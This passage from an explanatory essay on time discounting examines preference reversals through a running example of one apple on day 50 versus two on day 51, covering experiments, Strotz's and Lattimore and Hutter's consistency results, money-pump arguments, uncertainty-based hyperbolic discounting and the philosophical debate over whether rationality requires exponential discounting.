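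*In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone* (Glautier et al., 2022) tested whether either curve, with separate rates for small and large rewards, can predict where reversals occur. The preregistered study first estimated each person's discount rates for £820 and £1,000. It then offered choices with delays at which that person should prefer the £1,000 if both sums were postponed, but the £820 if it was available at once. The money was hypothetical and everyone answered in one sitting, so the study tested static reversals.

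Few of the 107 people in the analysis reversed. Most took the £820 both times, whether the delays were chosen for the hyperbola or for the exponential curve. One likely reason is that the researchers estimated discount rates from delays averaging 4.3 months, then used them to predict choices at delays averaging 54.4 months. The result counts against using a fitted curve to predict when people will switch, but these people may well reverse at shorter delays.

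### Changes in appetite and need

People who switched in Read and colleagues' second experiment often said their circumstances had changed. One had just given notice at work and wanted cheering up, and another had remembered a husband's birthday. Such surprises can make someone more or less patient, which fits the nearly equal numbers of switches in each direction. Someone who planned to wait for two apples may likewise take the single apple on day 50 because they missed lunch.

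New information can also make people change their choice. Christensen-Szalanski (1984) found that many women who had opposed anaesthesia during childbirth changed their minds once labour became painful. Later writers cited this as evidence of hyperbolic discounting, but Read and colleagues note that almost all of the women were having their first child and may not have known how painful it would be.

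The snack choices need a different explanation, because nearly all the changes went one way. Hunger clearly affected what people chose. Of the 50 people who were hungry at both choices, 39 chose the unhealthy snack a week ahead, compared with 13 of the 50 who were hungry at neither. But a change in hunger can't explain the result, because in these two groups, where hunger was the same both times, 32 people switched to the unhealthy snack and only three to fruit.

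Another possible explanation, from George Loewenstein's theory of visceral arousal, is that seeing or smelling food makes people want it. People can usually see food that they can eat at once, so the snack experiment cannot separate the effect of a short delay from the effect of seeing a chocolate bar on the table. A test with apples would vary delay and visibility independently, for example by showing people an apple that they could have only in 50 days.

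### The difficulty of valuing delayed rewards

Working out what a delayed reward is worth takes effort, and people may do it badly. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) tested this by asking people to value payments that involved no delay, such as $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4 percent each time. The correct value falls exponentially, but people valued the payments as if each early step took off a far larger percentage than each later one. This decline was 86 percent as strong as the decline in impatience found with real delays. People who valued the shrunken payments lower or higher also tended to value delayed payments lower or higher, with a correlation of 0.34.

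People make these errors because they respond too little to the length of a wait. That could explain much of the falling discount rate in Thaler's questionnaire, but not the reversal in the apple example, where the extra wait for the second apple is one day in both choices.

Enke and colleagues checked this by postponing both payments by four or six months while keeping the wait between them the same. With real delays, postponement lowered the implied yearly discount rate by about four percentage points, a change in the same direction as the apple pattern. In the matching tasks with shrunken payments, the rate rose by about four points. Postponement had no larger an effect on people who were unsure of their answers than on people who were sure. Difficulty therefore explains much of the evidence usually cited alongside the apples, but it doesn't explain the apple pattern itself, which was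 small when the choice involved money.

### Reviews of the evidence

In 2015 Sprenger judged that most experiments had measured "hallmarks" of dynamic inconsistency, such as static reversals, and that few had followed people over time. He found the evidence from experiments with direct consumption compelling, but warned that some of the problems with money experiments may affect them too. Ten years later, Cerrone and colleagues reached a similar view in their survey. They found that present bias tends to be stronger for food, drink and work than for money, where it is often weak or absent.

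In some experiments, people choose in advance and then again on the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show that if researchers record only which option each person prefers, different assumptions about what people learned in the meantime can explain the same changes of choice. Someone who plans to wait for two apples and then takes one may have a hyperbolic discount function, or may have been hungrier on the day than they expected. Strack and Taubinsky also show that researchers can separate such explanations if they measure the strength of the preference, for instance by asking how much money would persuade the person to wait.

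## Is the pattern irrational, and what happens to an agent that discounts this way?

In the experiments, many people kept to their advance choices. An agent that reapplies the same hyperbolic curve every day would not, because on day 50 the single apple is immediate and the agent takes it. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked which discount functions avoid such changes of plan. He imagined a person who starts to follow the best plan for using a fixed stock of goods over a period, then reconsiders it with the same tastes and information. He proved that if the discount function depends only on delay, the person is sure to keep the original plan only when discounting is exponential.

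Let D(t) be the weight on a delay of t days, with D(0) = 1. On day 0, the weight on day 51 is D(51)/D(50) times the weight on day 50. On day 50, those two days are one day and no days away, so the ratio is D(1). If the two ratios differ, then for some value of v the agent's preference between one apple on day 50 and two on day 51 reverses between day 0 and day 50. An agent that never reverses, whatever the rewards and dates, therefore needs D(t + 1)/D(t) = D(1) at every delay, so its weights are 1, δ, δ² and so on, with δ = D(1).

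The condition that only delay matters is important because value can also depend on the date. Strotz's example is that he may value champagne more on 26 September, his birthday. This extra value stays the same as the date approaches, so it causes no change of plan.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, found the general rule for agents that may use a different set of weights at each time. Such an agent never changes its plans, in any environment, if and only if the weights it uses at each later time are proportional to the original ones. If d_k(t) is the weight that the agent gives on day k to a reward on day t, the rule is

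d_k(t) = α_k · d_0(t) for every t from k onwards,

where α_k is a positive number that may differ from day to day. Multiplying every weight by the same number changes no ranking, so proportional weights are enough. They are also necessary, because if the ratio between two weights changed, some pair of rewards on those two dates would change places.

The rule allows a hyperbolic agent to keep its plans. For example, two agents could both have v = 1.2 and k = 0.5, but one resets its curve every day, so that the present always has a weight of 1, while the other keeps the weights it set on day 0.

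| Agent and date of choice | One apple on day 50 | Two apples on day 51 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents, day 0 | 1/26 = 0.038 | 1.2/26.5 = 0.045 | Two |
| Resetting agent, day 50 | 1 | 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 | One |
| Agent with day 0 weights, day 50 | 0.038 | 0.045 | Two |

On day 0, both agents would take one apple today over two tomorrow, so both show the static reversal, but only the resetting agent later shows the dynamic one. The other agent stays consistent but violates time invariance, because it takes the single apple on day 0 yet waits for two on day 50. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, describes an agent of this kind and asks why the length of its past should affect how much it cares about its near future. On day 50, a new agent starting with the same curve would take the single apple, while the older agent would wait for two.

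### Trading the apples back and forth

The usual argument that reversals are irrational is that a trader can profit from them. Suppose the resetting agent owns a voucher for one apple on day 50. On day 0 a trader offers to exchange it for a voucher for two apples on day 51, for a fee of a tenth of the value of an apple, payable on day 50. On day 0 the agent values the two apples at 1.18 times the single apple, so it accepts.

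On day 50 the trader offers to swap back for the same fee. To the agent, the pair is now worth 0.8 of an apple and the single apple minus the fee is worth 0.9, so it accepts again. It ends with the apple it had at the start, minus a fifth of an apple in fees.

Ahmed constructs the same trap in units of well-being. Alice expects 60 units on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she values a Thursday unit at 0.8 of a Wednesday unit, so she gives up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 on Thursday. By Tuesday she values a Thursday unit at 0.2 of a Wednesday unit, so she gives up 40 on Thursday for 10 on Wednesday. She ends up with 50 units on each day, 10 fewer than she first expected. Ahmed proves that a trader can do this to anyone who violates stationarity but is equally patient at all times.

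How badly an agent does depends on whether it foresees that it will change its mind. A naive agent expects to keep its plan, while a sophisticated agent foresees the change and chooses the best plan it will actually carry out, which Strotz calls consistent planning. An agent that can bind itself in advance, like Ulysses at the mast, can keep the plan it prefers on day 0. The last column below gives the value of each result to the agent on day 0, counting an apple on day 50 as 1.

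| Agent | What it does | Result | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Accepts both swaps | One apple, minus two fees | 0.80 |
| Sophisticated | Refuses the first swap | One apple | 1.00 |
| Able to bind itself | Accepts the first swap and rules out the second | Two apples, minus one fee | 1.08 |

The sophisticated agent escapes the trader but gives up an exchange it would have liked to make. It would therefore trade up to 0.08 of an apple for a lock on the second voucher. The agent that keeps its day 0 weights gets the same 1.08 without a lock, because it refuses to swap back.

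Whether foresight helps Alice depends on how the offers arrive, although Ahmed claims that it makes no difference. If she knows that Tuesday's offer will come in any case, and that she will accept it, she still does better by Monday's standards to accept Monday's offer too. Accepting both leaves her with the equivalent of 90 Wednesday units, while accepting only Tuesday's leaves her with 86. If Tuesday's offer comes only after she has accepted Monday's, she can refuse Monday's and keep 108. The apple trade works this second way, since an agent without the pair of apples has nothing to swap back.

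Strotz found many signs that people pay to bind themselves. He took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner, and he mentions Christmas savings clubs with poor returns. Laibson's illiquid assets also bind their owners. Strotz was more puzzled that people do not bind themselves more often, and he attributed this to uncertainty. Someone who has locked away two apples until day 51 cannot change the plan if they miss lunch on day 50.

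### Postponing a reward forever

An agent can also end up with nothing without any trader. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a reward at any step, and the reward grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on towards 1. The agent gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and none to later ones. At the first step it plans to collect 2/3 at the second, but at the second it prefers to wait for 3/4 at the third. It keeps putting off collection by one step in this way, so it never collects anything.

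This agent doesn't discount hyperbolically. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.5 would take the 1/2 at once, since 2/3 one step later is worth only 0.44. But a hyperbolic agent can postpone a chore in the same way. Suppose the chore takes one unit of effort today and 20 percent more with each day of delay. With k = 0.5, the discounted effort is 1 today, 0.8 tomorrow, 0.69 in three or four days, and more after that. A naive agent plans to do the chore in three or four days. Every morning it makes the same calculation and postpones the chore again, so the chore keeps growing. Strotz calls this the "mañana effect".

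Lattimore and Hutter also work out how a sophisticated agent handles the growing reward. They treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game and look for a policy that no player has a reason to abandon when its turn comes. Exactly two policies qualify: collecting at every odd step and collecting at every even step. Under the second, the agent waits once and then collects 2/3. It doesn't wait again at the second step because it knows that it would not collect at the third. Here the first player can choose between the two policies, but in general such games can have several solutions with different rewards, and the theory doesn't determine which one the players will follow. Lattimore and Hutter take this as a further reason to give an agent consistent weights from the start.

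Lattimore and Hutter study artificial agents that learn from rewards, which usually discount exponentially. But some programs, including many that play games, look ahead a fixed number of steps and so use the inconsistent weights of the example. Lattimore and Hutter note that this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely in practice, presumably because few games offer a reward that keeps growing while the player waits. They also prove that small departures from consistent weights, such as rounding errors, can cause only small losses.

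### When the reward may disappear

An agent may discount hyperbolically for a good reason, namely that it doesn't know how safe a promise is. If a promised apple runs a constant risk λ of disappearing at each moment, it is still there after t days with probability e^(−λt), and an agent that cares only about this risk discounts exponentially. In 1998 Peter Sozou considered an agent that knows the risk is constant but does not know its size. Suppose its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, in which lower risks are more likely than higher ones. The probability that the apple is still there is then the average over all values of λ:

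∫ e^(−λt) · (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

The discount curve is a hyperbola. It flattens because a promise that has lasted 50 days is probably one of the safe ones, so waiting one more day adds little risk.

The same reasoning applies if the apples are still on offer on day 50. Their survival is evidence that the risk is low, so the agent's mean estimate of the risk falls from k to k/(1 + 50k), or from 0.5 to 0.019 per day when k = 0.5. The weight on tomorrow rises from 0.67 to 0.98, which makes two apples tomorrow worth 1.18 times as much as one today, so the agent waits. Its new weights are proportional to the old ones, as Lattimore and Hutter's rule requires. This also gives one answer to Ahmed's question about the agent that grows more patient with time, since the agent's experience can be evidence about the reward it is waiting for.

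Ahmed criticises Sozou for claiming that such an agent reverses its preference, while Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, credits him with an agent whose choices are consistent. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, go further and argue that the agent should become more determined to wait as the date approaches. With exact updating, however, it stays equally determined, because the pair is worth 1.18 times as much as the single apple on every day up to day 50.

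Halevy proves more generally that an agent with exponential pure time preference makes consistent plans if it updates its beliefs correctly, however the risk changes over time. Such an agent shows the static apple pattern if the risk falls with time. A stranger's promise may work like this, since a stranger who has kept a promise for a year will probably keep it for another week. The risk of dying, however, rises with age after childhood, so Halevy adds that people do not know how frail they are and learn by surviving that they are probably robust.

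Dasgupta and Maskin try to explain why people and animals reverse their preferences by considering rewards that may come early. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, and the blackberries are better but will probably ripen later. At first the blackberries are worth waiting for, partly because they may ripen ahead of time. As days pass and they don't, early ripening becomes less likely, and the bird does better to switch to the raspberries. Evolution could then have produced an urge to switch that usually helps but misleads when the dates are certain, as they are for apples on days 50 and 51.

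An agent who discounts by a mixture of exponential rates can be exploited if it has nothing to learn from as time passes. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people may rationally care less about their distant future because fewer psychological connections, such as memories and character traits, will link them to it. Ahmed replies that these connections fade at different speeds. If half of someone's memories and a fifth of their traits disappeared each day, and both counted equally, a unit of well-being in two days would be worth 0.68 times as much as a unit in one day, and a unit in three days would be worth 0.72 times as much as a unit in two. The decline slows, as in Sozou's model. But each day the person starts again from their present memories and traits, so the curve resets and a trader can exploit them.

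Engineers have built the same mixture into learning agents. In 2019 William Fedus and colleagues trained an agent to estimate the value of its actions at many exponential discount rates at once, and combined the estimates into an approximately hyperbolic value. They found that learning over several time horizons often improved performance in video games, even without hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic agent of this kind can reverse its preferences if the mixture stays fixed, because it restarts its discount curve at every step. It doesn't reverse them if it shifts weight towards the lower rates as it survives, in the proportions that Sozou's model requires.

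### Does rationality require exponential discounting?

People who show the apple pattern have not yet changed their minds, so the argument from exploitation doesn't apply to them directly. Callender (2021), in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, therefore builds the best argument he can for the exponential norm before rejecting it. In this argument, people should be time-consistent because otherwise others can exploit them, and they should satisfy time invariance because a date alone is an arbitrary reason for a preference. Halevy proved that these two conditions together imply stationarity, and stationarity with some standard axioms gives exponential discounting.

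Callender objects to both premises. To exploit a hyperbolic discounter, a trader must know when the person will change their mind and at what price, and most people never meet such a trader. This makes the loss less likely, but a naive agent can harm itself without a trader, as in the example of the growing chore.

Callender also doubts that people should always honour their earlier preferences. Someone who buys a bright orange car because they wanted one ten years ago seems strange rather than rational. Tastes, information and values change, so a person at 50 need not follow the preferences they had at 20. This is a good reason not to demand consistency over a lifetime, but it is a weaker defence of the resetting agent, which has the same tastes on day 50 as on day 0 and has learned nothing new. Callender accepts that the exponential norm may hold where little changes, as when someone sets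 an alarm in the evening for work the next morning.

Strotz had already seen that it is hard to say which of a person's conflicting preferences should count. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the estate and each year passes it on to the next. He saw "nothing patently irrational" in such a conflict, provided the person takes it into account when planning. He suggested trusting people's decisions about their own future as long as none of the dates involved is close. That would mean trusting the choice a person makes on day 0 between one apple on day 50 and two on day 51, rather than the choice they make on day 50.

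Callender objects to time invariance on the grounds that nobody has a preference about time alone. People who want something sooner also know that they will age, that they may die, and that circumstances will change. He argues that a norm that applies only without all such reasons gives real people little guidance on how to choose. He also points out that the norm concerns only the shape of the discount function. An exponential discounter satisfies it even if they would want more than a thousand trillion apples in 50 days in exchange for one now.

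Smartt (2021), in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting*, gives two replies. First, a preference with a legitimate basis can still be arbitrary if the person gives that basis too much weight, as when someone takes a doughnut today because they overestimate how unpleasant a week's wait would be. Second, there may be a fact about what a preference rests on even if observers can't tell what it is. If so, a person whose preference rests on the date alone violates the norm against arbitrary preferences. Smartt acknowledges that these replies defend the norm without giving a positive reason to accept it.

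Two years after attacking the norm, Callender offered a new argument for it in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (2023). He starts from the old philosophical view that the timing of a benefit has no importance in itself, and separates two versions of it. On the first, it should not matter whether an event is present or future, so Day 50 becoming "today" is no reason to change a choice. This gives time consistency. On the second, the calendar date should not matter, which gives time invariance. Time consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity.

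He does not claim this settles the matter, because people's preferences still change and some dates really are special. He likes the proposal to count a special date as part of the outcome's value, as with Strotz's birthday champagne. That leaves the norm to apply to preferences that change only because a date has become the present, as the resetting agent's do on day 50.

The argument may rule out all discounting of well-being. In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, a reply to Callender's earlier paper, Greene points out that philosophers who think timing unimportant reject any such discounting. Using their view to defend exponential discounting is like quoting someone who thinks all taxation is theft in support of a flat tax. Callender accepts in the later paper that a stricter form of neutrality leads to a discount rate of zero, which counts as exponential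 discounting with δ = 1.

In Greene's version of the apple story, a person takes one cookie today over two tomorrow, but chooses to wait for two when both options are far in the future. Most economists would see a problem only once the person makes both choices, and on a permissive view, neither choice is a mistake. Greene thinks the first choice is already a mistake if the person takes one cookie partly because it comes sooner, since they then accept a life that is worse by their own standards for an arbitrary reason. Greene accepts the choice if it rests only on other reasons, such as the risk that the cookies will go stale or that the researcher is lying.

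Greene also answers Callender's point that nobody chooses on the basis of time alone. Someone who picks a fish and chip shop because it is cheap and because it is likely to give them food poisoning still has one bad reason, even though the other is good. On this view, the debate depends on whether we may criticise what people prefer, or only whether their preferences fit together. If we may criticise what they prefer, Greene recommends zero discounting. If not, he sees no reason to insist on exponential discounting, because a preference held today and a different one held in 50 days do not contradict each other the way two preferences held at once can.
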